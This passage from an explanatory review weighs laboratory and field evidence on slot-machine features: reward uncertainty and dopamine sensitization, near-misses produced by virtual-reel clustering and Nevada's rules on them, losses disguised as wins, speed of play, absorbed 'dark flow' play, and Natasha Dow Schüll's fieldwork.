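| 1 | No light, 25%, 50%, 100% | The 50% group moved most on the higher dose |
| 2 | No light, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | The 50% group moved most on the lower dose, but the 25% group moved most on the final higher dose |
| 3 | As in 2, with a strain more prone to sensitization | The 50% group moved most on the final tests of both doses |

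The effects were modest. Tests of whether the groups differed overall mostly fell short of significance, so the case for an effect depends on planned comparisons between pairs of groups. The 50% group came first in four of the five comparisons used for an overall ranking, a statistically significant result. But the five comparisons came from only three sets of rats, so they are weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be. During training, rats generally poked their noses into the sucrose opening more often when sucrose was more likely, just as the monkeys licked more when reward was more likely. In both species, any effect of uncertainty appeared in other measures.

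Singer's result is much stronger, and Zack and colleagues suggest that the longer training or the need to press a lever might explain the difference. Either would matter for slot machines, where players press a button and may continue for years. Zack and colleagues also argue that a 50% chance is realistic because a commercial slot machine paid out on 45.8% of spins, but that figure counts every payout, however small.

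More movement on amphetamine is an indirect sign of "wanting". In the 2015 experiment with levers, restraint increased the rats' later response to amphetamine without increasing their attraction to the lever. A rat sensitized to amphetamine is therefore not necessarily more drawn to cues.

The rat gambling task resembles gambling more closely. Rats choose between options that differ in their prizes and penalties, and the options with the largest prizes earn less overall because their losses bring long waits. According to Zack and colleagues, Zeeb and colleagues found that rats with a history of variable rewards made riskier choices than rats with a history of fixed ones. When Barrus and Winstanley (2016) added lights and sounds to wins without changing the prizes or odds, rats chose the risky options more often. The lights and sounds might have had this effect by making the options more "wanted",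 making wins more enjoyable, or drawing attention away from losses.

### Scans of people with gambling disorder

If gambling sensitizes people, those with gambling disorder should also release more dopamine when given amphetamine. Boileau and colleagues scanned men with the disorder and healthy men, and found this difference in the parts of the striatum that researchers associate with habits and movement. The groups did not differ in the part containing the nucleus accumbens, where animal studies usually find sensitization, though men with more severe symptoms released more dopamine there.

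The scans can't show whether gambling caused the difference or the difference came first. Their results also contrast with those for drugs. Zack and colleagues report that people dependent on drugs consistently release less dopamine than others when given a stimulant, possibly because of recent heavy use. According to *Amphetamine Sensitization Alters Reward Processing in the Human Striatum and Amygdala*, decisive scanning evidence of sensitization in human drug dependence is relatively lacking. Human gamblers thus fit the rat model of drug sensitization better than human drug users do, which makes the scans questionable evidence that gambling works like a drug.

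Other researchers measure brain activity while people wait for a reward and when they learn the result. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* associates the waiting period with "wanting" and the result with "liking". If that is right and sensitization increases wanting, people with gambling disorder should show more activity while they wait. When Luijten and colleagues (2017) pooled imaging studies, they found that people with gambling disorder had less activity in the striatum during anticipation than healthy people did. But many of these tasks use ordinary cues for money, and sensitization should apply to gambling cues, so the pooled result arguably doesn't count for or against sensitization.

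Brain activity when the result appears is also a poor measure of how much the player likes it. In the example above, a win with a 10% chance produces a prediction error of 0.9 and a win with a 90% chance produces an error of 0.1, even if the player enjoys them equally. De Ruiter and colleagues found impaired processing of moderate wins and losses in people with gambling disorder. People with the disorder may enjoy moderate wins less, learn less from them, or have come to expect bigger ones.

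Tremblay and colleagues had people play a real slot machine after taking either a placebo or haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. On placebo, healthy players bet somewhat more after larger wins, but people with gambling disorder did not do so consistently. Haloperidol restored the usual pattern in people with gambling disorder. Dopamine evidently affects how they respond to wins, but a change in bet size could reflect motivation, learning or enjoyment.

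### The missing measure of liking

Lever contacts, nose pokes and movement on amphetamine measure pursuit or drug response. They don't show whether rats given uncertain rewards enjoy their sucrose more, less or the same. Surprise might make the sucrose more enjoyable, which would explain the greater pursuit. Experimenters could check by scoring licks and gapes, which they already use to measure liking in other studies.

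The closest test in this line of work reduces the value of the reward and then checks whether the animal still approaches the cue, a behavior called sign-tracking. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reported that sign-tracking persisted. But *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* cites work by Derman and colleagues, who reported that sign-tracking did respond to devaluation. Even if the first result is more typical, it concerns what rats do after a reward has become worse, and does not show that uncertainty increases pursuit when the reward stays as pleasant as before.

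Experiments with people have mostly measured attention. In a common task, people search a screen for a diamond and earn points for speed. The colour of a circle they should ignore indicates how much they could win. Circles that signal large rewards distract them. Heck and colleagues report that circles with more uncertain outcomes are also more distracting, even when looking at them impairs performance. They extend the argument to notifications and endless feeds only by analogy. They also warn that publication bias may affect research on human sign-tracking, because null results often appear only in dissertations.

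To measure persistence, Shen and colleagues offered healthy people points for repeating tasks such as running laps of a track. People were more likely to continue for an uncertain 3 or 5 points than for a certain 5, but only when they learned the result immediately after each round. Zack and colleagues infer that people value resolving uncertainty, and compare the desire to do so with an appetite. But satisfying an appetite is often pleasant, and people may have kept going because they enjoyed finding out the result.

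To test the theory directly in gamblers, an experimenter would need to deliver the same average payout predictably to some and unpredictably to others. During play, the gamblers would separately rate how much they wanted the next spin and how much they enjoyed the last one. Because ratings miss unconscious "wanting", the experimenter would also need to measure how much effort the gamblers would make to continue. If uncertainty increased their effort but left their enjoyment unchanged, its effect in people would match the theory.

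## Laboratory experiments on near-misses

A near-miss is a loss that looks like a win, such as two cherries followed by a lemon. A basketball player who nearly scores learns that a small correction might be enough, but a slot machine player learns nothing from a near-miss because each spin is independent and there is no way to aim. Psychologists have long suspected that near-misses keep people playing anyway, and manufacturers have built machines that show a lot of them.

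### How machines show extra near-misses

Extra near-misses depend on virtual reels, the long software reels that set the odds on modern machines. In the patent for the technique, *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*, Telnaes (1984) wanted a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has". According to the patent, adding physical reels or stops would allow larger jackpots but make the machine bigger, and players think big machines pay badly. Virtual reels allow larger jackpots by lengthening the odds without changing how the machine looks. In the patent's example, 2 of the 22 physical stops show a cherry but only 3 of the 44 virtual stops lead to one, so the chance of a cherry falls from 9.1% to 6.8%.

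Virtual reels produce extra near-misses only when designers use clustering, which means assigning many virtual stops to the blanks just above and below the jackpot symbol. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, described a reel with 72 virtual stops, with one assigned to the jackpot symbol and five to each of the blanks beside it. On average, the jackpot symbol therefore stopped just above or below the payline, the line on which symbols must match, ten times for every time it landed there.

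Suppose a machine has three such reels with 64 virtual stops each. On each reel, one stop leads to the jackpot symbol and ten lead to the blanks beside it.

Chance of the jackpot = (1/64)³ = 1 in 262,144

Chance of two jackpot symbols, then an adjacent blank = (1/64)² × (10/64) = about 1 in 26,214

The near-miss comes up ten times as often as the jackpot. It would come up only twice as often if every stop were equally likely and the jackpot symbol had one blank on each side. The table also gives the chance that all three reels show a jackpot symbol on the payline or just beside it.

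| Reels | Jackpot | Two jackpot symbols, then an adjacent blank | Jackpot symbol in view on all three reels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 equally likely stops | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 5,324 | 1 in 394 |
| 64 virtual stops, no clustering | 1 in 262,144 | 1 in 131,072 | 1 in 9,709 |
| 64 virtual stops, ten on adjacent blanks | 1 in 262,144 | 1 in 26,214 | 1 in 197 |

The clustered machine shows three jackpot symbols anywhere in the window twice as often as a machine with 22 equally likely stops per reel, but its jackpot is about 25 times rarer. Of every 1,331 times the clustered machine shows all three symbols, 1,330 are losses.

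Virtual reels did not always come with big jackpots, though manufacturers defended them as a way to offer bigger ones. Harrigan found a game whose jackpot had odds of 1 in 262,144 but paid only 1,000 credits on a one-credit bet. A machine with 10,648 combinations could easily pay that much and still make a profit.

### What Nevada banned

The Nevada State Gaming Control Board held a hearing on virtual reels in 1983, after a casino company had tried them on 44 machines in Las Vegas. Harrigan quotes the transcripts. The president of a distributor for Bally, a rival manufacturer, wrote that virtual reels misled players visually. Raymond Pike, a lawyer for another manufacturer, IGT, said it would be false advertising to show jackpot symbols above and below the payline more often than they really came up. He added that if the board allowed this, IGT would certainly want to do it too. The board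 unanimously approved virtual reels after hearing that the machines did not show jackpot symbols in this way.

In 1988 and 1989, the Nevada Gaming Commission considered a different technique, used by the Japanese-owned company Universal. Universal's machines first determined at random whether a spin had won. If it had lost, the software selected a losing display from a table, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline itself. The commission voted 4 to 1 that this went too far and ordered Universal to alter nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 slot machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Universal's lawyer objected that competitors did the same above and below the payline.

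Ed Allen, who ran the state's testing laboratory, defended the distinction. A patient player could estimate the odds on other machines by counting how often each jackpot symbol landed on the payline, but this method gave the wrong answer on Universal's machines. Nevada then banned any "variable secondary decision which affects the result shown to the player", but still allowed clustering. Ontario's draft standards of 2007 let a jackpot symbol appear beside the payline up to 12 times for every time it landed there, while Australia and New Zealand banned misleading near-misses.

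Nevada's ruling concerned honesty, so the commission did not have to decide whether near-misses made anyone play longer. There was little evidence on that question at the time.

### The experiments behind the standard claim

Skinner suggested in 1953 that if three bars bring a jackpot, two bars eventually become rewarding in themselves, at no cost to the casino. Psychologists have since revised the theory behind his suggestion, as Pisklak, Yong and Spetch point out in their review of the experiments, *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*. A signal paired with a reward generally has to predict that reward to become rewarding itself, and a near-miss does not make the next spin more likely to win.

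*An Analysis of Behaviour on Near-miss Feedback in Slot-machine-like Contexts* (Yong, 2018) describes an early experiment that Strickland and Grote ran in 1967 with rural high-school students. For half the students, the winning symbol appeared 70% of the time on the first reel, 50% on the second and 30% on the third. For the other half, the percentages were 30%, 50% and 70%. If the reels were independent, both groups would win 10.5% of spins, but the first group would see two winning symbols followed by a miss on 24.5% of spins, compared with 4.5% for the second group.

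After 100 compulsory spins, significantly more of the first group chose to go on playing, but those who continued played a similar number of spins in both groups. Reid tried to repeat the result in 1986 with undergraduates, using a card game and a simulated slot machine. Only the slot machine results were in the same direction, and neither experiment found a significant effect.

The belief that near-misses work best at a rate of about 30% comes largely from Kassinove and Schare's 2001 experiment. Participants played for money on a simulated four-reel machine and saw near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After 50 spins, the machine showed no more wins or near-misses, and the experimenters measured how long people kept playing.

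| Near-miss rate during the first 50 spins | Average number of further spins | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 45% | 6.7 | 8.2 |

The group that played the most averaged only about four more spins than the others, and the spread within each group was larger than its average. Since nobody can play fewer than zero spins, a few very persistent people must have pulled the averages up. Pisklak and his colleagues argue that this skew makes Kassinove and Schare's statistical tests unreliable. They also find it puzzling that the groups differed at all, because nobody saw any near-misses during the test phase.

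Kassinove and Schare proposed that the peak occurs because rare near-misses are not paired with wins often enough to become rewarding, while frequent ones lose their value because most are not followed by a win. Yong replies that this explanation does not fit the experiment's design, which did not systematically pair near-misses with wins at any frequency.

In other experiments, the near-miss rate that produced the most persistence varied. Harrigan cites a roulette study by Chantal and Vallerand in which people persisted most when near-misses occurred on 30% of spins. When MacLin and colleagues tested recreational slot players with the same three rates as Kassinove and Schare, persistence was highest at 45%, though the differences were not significant. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments and found an effect in only one, where persistence peaked at 66%. Their participants played for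 points, which may have weakened any effect.

In *Near wins prolong gambling on a video lottery terminal*, Côté and colleagues (2003) had people play for real money on a three-reel machine. The first 48 games included 9 wins and 12 near-misses, and then the wins stopped. One group continued to see near-misses on about a quarter of games, while the other saw none. The group that saw near-misses played 33% more games.

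A near-miss came just before each of the nine wins. During the first 48 games, players therefore won 75% of the games that followed a near-miss, and a player who noticed this had a good reason to continue after seeing another one. The comparison group also had an extra clue that the machine had changed, because two kinds of outcome had disappeared instead of one. Either of these could explain the result even if near-misses have no appeal on a normal machine.

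### Unpleasant but motivating

In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) asked 40 volunteers about near-misses in a game with two reels of six pictures. Either the volunteer or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, and then the right reel spun. If the same picture stopped on the payline, the volunteer won 50p. If it stopped one place away, the spin was a near-miss. Near-misses made up a third of spins, the proportion expected by chance with six positions.

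After each spin, the volunteers rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the picture themselves, near-misses pleased them less than other losses but made them keener to continue. Near-misses did not make them keener when the computer had chosen. Clark and colleagues suggest that people take a near-miss as a sign that they are getting better at the game, which makes sense only if they feel in control of it.

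This looks like "wanting" without liking, although the volunteers were rating a single result, and someone can be annoyed by a near-miss while enjoying the game. The experimenters also did not check whether a stronger wish to continue led to more play.

Clark and colleagues also scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers. Near-misses produced more activity than other losses in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. Wins also activated both regions. The striatum responded to near-misses regardless of who had chosen the picture, but near-misses increased the wish to play only when the player had chosen it. The response in the striatum alone therefore cannot explain the wish.

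In *Autonomic responses during Gambling*, Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues (2022) cite three later imaging studies that found especially strong responses to near-misses among problem gamblers. Dymond and colleagues, who conducted one of these studies, claimed "convincing evidence" that such responses help to maintain problem gambling. But they compared brain activity with questionnaire answers and did not measure how long anyone played. The strong responses might also be a result of years of gambling rather than a cause of it.

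### Pigeons, students and a problem with the method

Pisklak, Yong and Spetch tested continued play with a simple game. A hungry pigeon pecked a white disc, and three circles then lit up one at a time from left to right. Three red circles brought food. In a near-miss, only the first two circles turned red. In a "far miss", only the last two did, so the bird could tell from the first circle that it had lost. Wins, near-misses and far misses each came up on a fifth of turns.

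The experimenters then stopped the food and replaced the wins with extra near-misses in one test and extra far misses in another. Eight birds each took both tests, pecking an average of 613 times with extra near-misses and 784 times with extra far misses. In a second version, where the losing circles turned blue instead of staying dark, the averages were 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant.

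Next, 296 students played a similar game on a computer. Each click cost 5 cents and had a one in five chance of winning 40 cents, so players made money on average until the wins stopped after 300 clicks. Only 178 students got that far. Those who then saw extra near-misses did not click significantly more than those who saw extra far misses. The experimenters calculated that the results were about 2.4 times as likely if near-misses had no effect as if they had one, which is only modest evidence of no effect. The sample was also too small to detect a small effect reliably.

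Pisklak and his colleagues then checked whether stopping the rewards was a good way to test the question. Eight new pigeons had a 50% chance of food each time they pecked the disc, and a coloured circle signalled the outcome 2.4 seconds before any food arrived. The food signal had clearly become attractive, because the birds began pecking at it but almost never pecked at the no-food signal, even though pecking at either did nothing.

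When the food stopped, the experimenters showed the food signal on 80% of turns in one test and on 20% in the other. This made almost no difference to how long the birds kept pecking the disc. If a signal that had reliably predicted food did not prolong pecking, a near-miss probably would not either. But the signal may have lost its value quickly once it no longer led to food, and eight birds may be too few to reveal a moderate difference. Pisklak and his colleagues call the method "at best, unreliable and, at worst, ineffective".

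That criticism applies to their own first two experiments as well as to the experiments by Kassinove and Schare and by Côté and colleagues. A method that does not detect the effect of a strong signal cannot show that near-misses have no effect.

In two studies that Pisklak and his colleagues review, pigeons given a choice consistently preferred options without near-misses. Yong gave people a choice, and they showed no preference. After a near-miss, rats in an experiment by Winstanley and colleagues often pressed the lever for collecting winnings, as if they had won. But near-misses did not make them start more games once the rewards had stopped.

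### Arousal, urges, play and stakes

The evidence that near-misses affect the body is fairly good. Hultman and colleagues had 270 young Swedish adults play 60 rounds of a game based on Clark's. Near-misses increased heart rate more than any other outcome and caused more sweating than ordinary losses. Most earlier studies had also found this difference in sweating, but their heart-rate results conflicted. But arousal is hard to interpret because frustration and excitement can both cause it. An equipment failure also removed everyone with a high problem-gambling score from the Swedish study's sweating results, so those results do not apply to the people of most concern.

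Of the near-miss effects, the increase in players' stated urge to continue has replicated best. Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, registered their predictions in advance and tested them on a three-reel online slot machine where one spin in three was a near-miss. Among 169 players, near-misses increased the wish to continue, as in 2009. But the players rated near-misses as more pleasant than other losses, the opposite of the earlier result, and a second group of 148 players did the same. Near-misses may therefore increase wanting without reducing liking, and they may increase liking too.

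Small details of the display might explain the reversal. In the 2009 experiment, the wish to continue rose mainly when the matching picture stopped just past the payline. Hultman and colleagues cite later studies in which that kind of near-miss was unpleasant and discouraging, while a picture that stopped just short of the payline was more pleasant and motivating.

Near-misses can increase the urge to gamble without leading people to gamble more. In *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, near-misses on scratch cards increased people's urge to gamble, and those with the strongest urges bought more cards. Stange and Dixon (2020) repeated the experiment with predictions registered in advance. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed, because near-misses again increased the urge but did not affect how many people bought cards.

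The evidence that near-misses make people play longer is the weakest, though researchers often treat the effect as established. King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, describe it as a known effect that peaks at a near-miss rate of 30%, before acknowledging the failed replications. They suggest that Pisklak and his colleagues may have missed the effect because their game had no spinning reels and showed only three symbols. That is possible, but it does not explain why Ghezzi and colleagues got inconsistent results from simulated slot machines. King-Parker and Sharman also cite a study of real casino roulette in which near-misses did not make people play longer but did affect where they placed their next bet. The study covered only 36 players and did not control which outcomes they saw.

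Near-misses do seem to affect how people play the next spin. In one further experiment by Palmer and colleagues, 170 players started the next spin sooner after a near-miss than after other losses. In another, 172 players placed larger bets after near-misses. Quaglieri, Pizzo and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling and virtual reality*, had 36 Italian students play a slot machine in a virtual-reality headset. Those with more signs of problem gambling bet more after near-misses than after other losses, but the sample was small, and probably few of the students had serious gambling problems.

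People usually pause after a win, so the faster play after near-misses suggests that a near-miss does not work like a small win. Frustration could explain the faster play, but not why participants rated near-misses as pleasant in the study by Palmer and colleagues.

Larger bets can increase gamblers' losses even if they don't play for longer, but the increase may be small. If near-misses come up on a third of spins and a player bets 10% more after each one, the average stake and the expected loss both rise by about 3%.

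## Laboratory experiments on disguised losses, speed and absorption

Unlike a near-miss, a loss disguised as a win pays something, so it might reward players even though they are losing money. Suppose a player stakes 20 credits, one on each of 20 lines across the screen, and a single line pays 5. The player has lost 15 credits. The machine would have gone quiet if no line had paid, but instead it highlights the matching symbols, draws a line through them and chimes while a counter marked "win" climbs to 5.

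### Why more lines mean more disguised losses

Each line is a separate bet on the same spin. To show what happens when players add lines, Harrigan and colleagues designed a toy game with 36 equally likely outcomes. On any single line, four outcomes pay, with prizes of 2, 2, 4 and 25 credits. A player who bets one credit per spin on one line and gets each outcome once stakes 36 credits and gets back 33, a return of 91.7%.

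| Lines, at one credit each | Outcomes returning the stake or more | Disguised losses | Outcomes paying nothing | Credits staked | Credits returned | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 33 | 91.7% |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 28 | 72 | 66 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 108 | 99 | 91.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 21 | 144 | 132 | 91.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 180 | 165 | 91.7% |

Every line has the same return, so betting on more lines doesn't change the overall return. But it raises the stake on each spin, so a given prize covers less of it. At 1 credit per line, a 2-credit prize doubles the player's money on one line, breaks even on two and leaves the player 3 credits down on five.

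Harrigan and colleagues also played 10,000 spins of a commercial game, Money Storm, half of them on one line and half on 20. The return was 90.5% in both cases. On one line, 15.4% of spins paid something, and none of these payouts were disguised losses. On 20 lines, 47.8% of spins paid something, but 62% of those payouts were smaller than the stake. They lost 475 credits on one line and 9,496 on 20, because each 20-line spin cost 20 times as much.

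When researchers recorded 83 people playing two multi-line machines, fewer than 6% of spins used a single line. Players may be choosing steadier payouts rather than seeking disguised losses. If a player of the toy game could stake five credits on one line, the standard deviation of the payout would be about 20.7 credits a spin. Spreading the five credits over five lines reduces it to about 9.0. Losing runs get shorter and the money usually lasts longer, so the choice is sensible as long as the total stake stays the same.

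Roulette players can also get payouts smaller than their total stake by splitting their bets. King-Parker and Sharman simulated 11 ways of betting, and two of them produced such payouts on roughly 10% to 15% of spins. But a roulette wheel lacks the sounds and animations that disguise these losses as wins on a slot machine.

### Whether players mistake them for wins

Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, measured students' physical responses as they played a real Lobstermania machine at $3.75 a spin. They chose students who had not played casino slot machines in the past year, so that none would already associate the sounds with money. The 40 students with usable recordings sweated about as much after disguised losses as after real wins, and more than after ordinary losses, though the differences were only just significant.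 Their hearts slowed noticeably only after real wins.

Later results on arousal are mixed. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* describes an experiment in which bigger wins made people sweat more. If that holds generally, disguised losses should excite players less than most real wins, because disguised losses have small payouts. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviews 11 studies of disguised losses, including one that found no effect on sweating.

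The evidence on memory is more consistent. In five of the studies, players overestimated how often they had won, and in two of those the size of the error depended on how many disguised losses they had seen. In one experiment, people judged their wins accurately on a one-line game but overestimated them on a 20-line game. When a 20-credit bet paid back just 2 credits, they also paused before the next spin, as people do after a win.

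Winning sounds seem to contribute to players' tendency to overestimate their wins. Barton and colleagues report that two studies linked the overestimates to the machine's sound effects. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) played a negative sound after both disguised and ordinary losses. Players' pauses after disguised losses then became more like their pauses after ordinary losses, and under some conditions players also gave lower estimates of their wins. British rules now restrict the celebration of disguised losses online.

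This research comes from a small group of researchers. Nine of the 11 studies were Canadian, and Harrigan, who co-wrote some of them, is also an author of the review. A bigger problem is that people who misremember their wins don't necessarily gamble more. The review's studies of behaviour measured which games people chose and how long they paused, not how long they kept gambling. Longer pauses, if anything, mean fewer spins an hour.

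In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) gave a £5 bonus to 990 British adults with experience of online slots. Participants could keep the money or gamble it at 30p a spin, and were free to quit. In the best-fitting model, players who had seen a few outcomes of each kind had a 6.9% chance of quitting after a win, 1.7% after an ordinary loss and 1.2% after a disguised loss.

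These results are weak evidence that disguised losses keep people playing. Everyone saw the same outcomes in the same order, so the differences in quitting may depend on when each outcome came up, and the gap between disguised and ordinary losses is tiny. Players' rate of quitting after disguised losses was also much closer to their rate after ordinary losses than after wins, which suggests they did not mistake disguised losses for wins. However, the game used different sounds for wins and disguised losses, to follow British rules, so the result might differ on machines that use the same celebratory effects for both.

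Disguised losses may also make the game more fun. Barton and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharman and colleagues in which players who saw disguised losses but no near-misses reported more enjoyment and more motivation to play.

### What faster spins do

Faster spins raise the hourly cost of play. Experiments can show whether players compensate by betting less or leaving sooner, and whether speed makes it harder to stop. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) found only 11 relevant studies, nine of them experiments.

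Players mostly enjoy faster games more. In an Australian laboratory, 24 gamblers rated a game with a spin every 3.5 seconds as more exciting than one with a spin every 5 seconds. In hotels and clubs around Sydney, more than 400 people were somewhat less satisfied with machines that researchers had slowed from 3 seconds to 5, though only 14% could identify the change. Almost as many intended to keep playing on the slowed machines (53%) as on the normal ones (54%). An experiment with 62 Norwegian students found no difference in enjoyment when the result took 0.4, 1.7 or 3 seconds to appear.

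The effect of speed on spending is much less clear. Sharpe and colleagues observed 779 gamblers in Australian venues and found no significant difference between 3.5-second and 5-second machines in time played, bets made or money lost. In the Australian laboratory, people played more games on the faster machine but did not spend significantly more. In a Canadian experiment comparing 5-second and 15-second machines, the faster group played more games and underestimated how many they had played, but did not spend significantly more time or money.

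The number of games people play can be a misleading measure of how long they play. In a Spanish experiment, ten people in treatment for gambling problems played an average of 56 games when the result took 2 seconds to appear and 39 when it took 10. If those delays made up most of each game, they spent about two minutes on the fast version and six and a half on the slow one, so they placed more bets on the fast version without playing it for longer.

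Spending did fall in a larger experiment with a bigger change in speed. Newall and other colleagues had 1,002 experienced online roulette players use either a normal game or one limited to a spin every 60 seconds. The normal game averaged 21 seconds between spins, according to CQUniversity. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that people playing the slower game gambled less money, even though they spent more time gambling. A large enough slowdown can evidently reduce spending, but going from 3 seconds to 5 on a slot machine might not.

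The evidence that faster games make it harder to stop is limited. Linnet and colleagues tested 15 pathological gamblers (the older clinical term for people with gambling disorder) and 15 people without gambling problems. With a spin every 2 seconds, nine of the pathological gamblers (60%) and one of the others (6.7%) continued until the experimenters stopped them. With a spin every 3 seconds, six (40%) and three (20%) did. The groups were small, and the experimenters could not control how much the machines paid. In another experiment, by Loba and colleagues, pathological gamblers found it harder to stop when the game was faster and had sound, but the experimenters had changed speed and sound together, so the effect of speed alone is unclear.

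In *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*, Harris, Gous and colleagues (2020) tested a narrower kind of control by having fifty regular gamblers without gambling problems play a simulated slot machine on which they had to avoid pressing the spin button whenever it turned red.

| Seconds per spin | Red signals on which players held back | Enjoyment (1–9) | Self-control players felt they had (1–9) |
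|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65.8% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 75.5% | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 4.5 | 86.7% | 3.4 | 7.0 |

Players made more mistakes at higher speeds without feeling any less in control. They also enjoyed the fast game most, so speed seems to increase liking, whatever it does to wanting. But failing to hold back a key press is very different from failing to stop gambling, and most people make more errors when they have to act quickly.

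Slowing a game by adding pauses may not work. Harris and colleagues made another 4.5-second version by spinning the reels for 1.5 seconds and then making players wait for 3. Players held back on only 74.5% of red signals and enjoyed this version least. Two machines with the same number of spins an hour can therefore affect players differently. In earlier experiments by Thompson and Corr with a computerized card game, a five-second pause seemed to help, because problem gamblers then persisted no longer than other people. The results may conflict because the games differed.

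With auto-play, the player sets up a series of spins and the software runs them without further button presses. Jonsson, Carlbring and Lindner (2024), in *Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines*, offered auto-play on 40 games at a real Swedish online casino for a set period, and total gambling probably rose. Continued gambling therefore doesn't seem to require that players press a button, and be rewarded for pressing it, on every spin.

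### Measuring the machine zone

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll drew on fieldwork to describe the "machine zone", a state in which gamblers lose track of time, money and their surroundings. Laboratory researchers study a similar state called "dark flow". Psychologists use "flow" to mean enjoyable absorption in an activity, and "dark" refers to the harm that absorbed gambling can cause.

Most of the laboratory evidence on absorption comes from asking players about it. *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes* describes a study in which Kruger and colleagues recruited 110 people, with an average age of about 60, at an Ontario casino. The participants played single-line and multi-line games, answered questions about what they were thinking during play, and filled in questionnaires on dark flow and mood. Kruger and colleagues' report, *Contrasting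 Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, describes absorbed play as narrowed attention combined with positive feelings. In the experiment that compared one-line and 20-line games, people with gambling problems felt more absorbed by the 20-line game.

*Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* links dark flow to depression, and depression to problem gambling. One proposed reason is that absorbed play gives people a break from low mood. That would fit Loba and colleagues' finding that the game relieved pathological gamblers' tension less when it was slowed down and the sound was turned off. But we should also expect a correlation if gambling losses make people depressed, or if depressed people are more likely to notice and report the contrast between playing and not playing.

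Questionnaire scores can also combine different states. Harris and colleagues found that players reported more trance-like experiences on slower games, although many writers assume that fast, rhythmic play produces a trance. On a scale from 5 to 25 covering feeling in a trance and losing track of time, players averaged 9.8 on the slowest game and 6.5 on the fastest. Boredom might explain this, since people can drift off because a game is dull. Players also had more time to lose track of on the slowest game, because each version had 90 spins, which took nearly seven minutes at the slowest speed and just over two at the fastest. All the averages were low, so probably few of the players came near the machine zone at any speed.

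Researchers can also have players respond to lights or shapes beside the game, and Diskin and Hodgins and, later, Murch and colleagues have used similar tasks. Slow or missed responses can indicate narrowed attention without relying on players' memory. But researchers can't tell from these responses whether a player is happily absorbed or anxiously watching their money run out, so they still need to ask about enjoyment.

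Absorbed play is pleasant, which counts against the claim that machine gamblers want to play without liking it. Someone who gambles to stay in a pleasant state is pursuing something they like, even if they hate the losses and later regret playing. Relief from misery may count as liking too. This does not rule out incentive salience theory, but a single session can't test it. Researchers would have to follow the same players for months or years to see whether their urge to play grew faster than their enjoyment.

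### Short sessions and small stakes

In a 2025 experiment, Newall and colleagues tested whether a choice of themes makes people play longer. Some participants could switch between four versions of a slot game with different pictures and sounds, while others had only one. Both groups averaged about 22 spins, and the choice of themes did not affect how likely people said they were to play again.

The experiment was large and the researchers registered their predictions in advance, so it is good evidence that themes matter little in a session like this one. But the median participant finished in under eight minutes, nobody could lose more than the £5 bonus, and 26% never spun. The researchers also excluded people with high scores on a problem gambling questionnaire, to protect them. Among those who took part, people with higher scores played for longer, so the excluded group might well have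 behaved differently.

The same limits apply to experiments that did find effects. Dixon and colleagues gave their students $200 to put into the machine, but the students could take home at most $20 in winnings. A sound that misleads beginners within minutes could plausibly mislead them in a casino too, though regular players may learn not to be fooled. It is much harder to infer what people do over months with their own money from a few minutes of play with the researchers' money. Ethics rules bar experimenters from letting people get into serious trouble in order to find out.

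Records of real gambling avoid these problems but have others. Newall and colleagues cite a study by Auer and Griffiths of more than 40,000 online gamblers, in which eight features of casino games explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people made. This suggests that the number of bets differs between people for many reasons besides the games they choose. It does not show that the features are harmless, because if almost every game on a site is fast, for example, comparing those games will reveal little about the effect of speed.

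## Fieldwork among machine gamblers and machine designers

Natasha Dow Schüll, the anthropologist who described the machine zone, studied people who had gambled their own money on machines for years. She made several long visits to Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007, one lasting 18 months. In her book *Addiction by Design* (2012), she argues that heavy players care more about staying absorbed than about winning, that the industry builds machines to keep them absorbed, and that addiction grows out of the interaction between players and machines.

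### Whom Schüll interviewed

Schüll began by studying how casino companies designed and managed their buildings. She then became curious about local residents, who could gamble in supermarkets, pharmacies and petrol stations as well as casinos. She met most of the gamblers she interviewed at Gamblers Anonymous or in group therapy at a clinic where she interned. To understand the machines they played, she read years of trade magazines, went to trade shows and interviewed executives, designers and marketers, most of whom talked openly. In a 2013 article for Risk&Regulation, she wrote that she had interviewed hundreds of gambling addicts and game designers.

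The first part of the book covers the design of casinos and machines, and the second covers how designers and players adapt to each other. The third is about the lives of addicted gamblers, and the last is about treatment and regulation.

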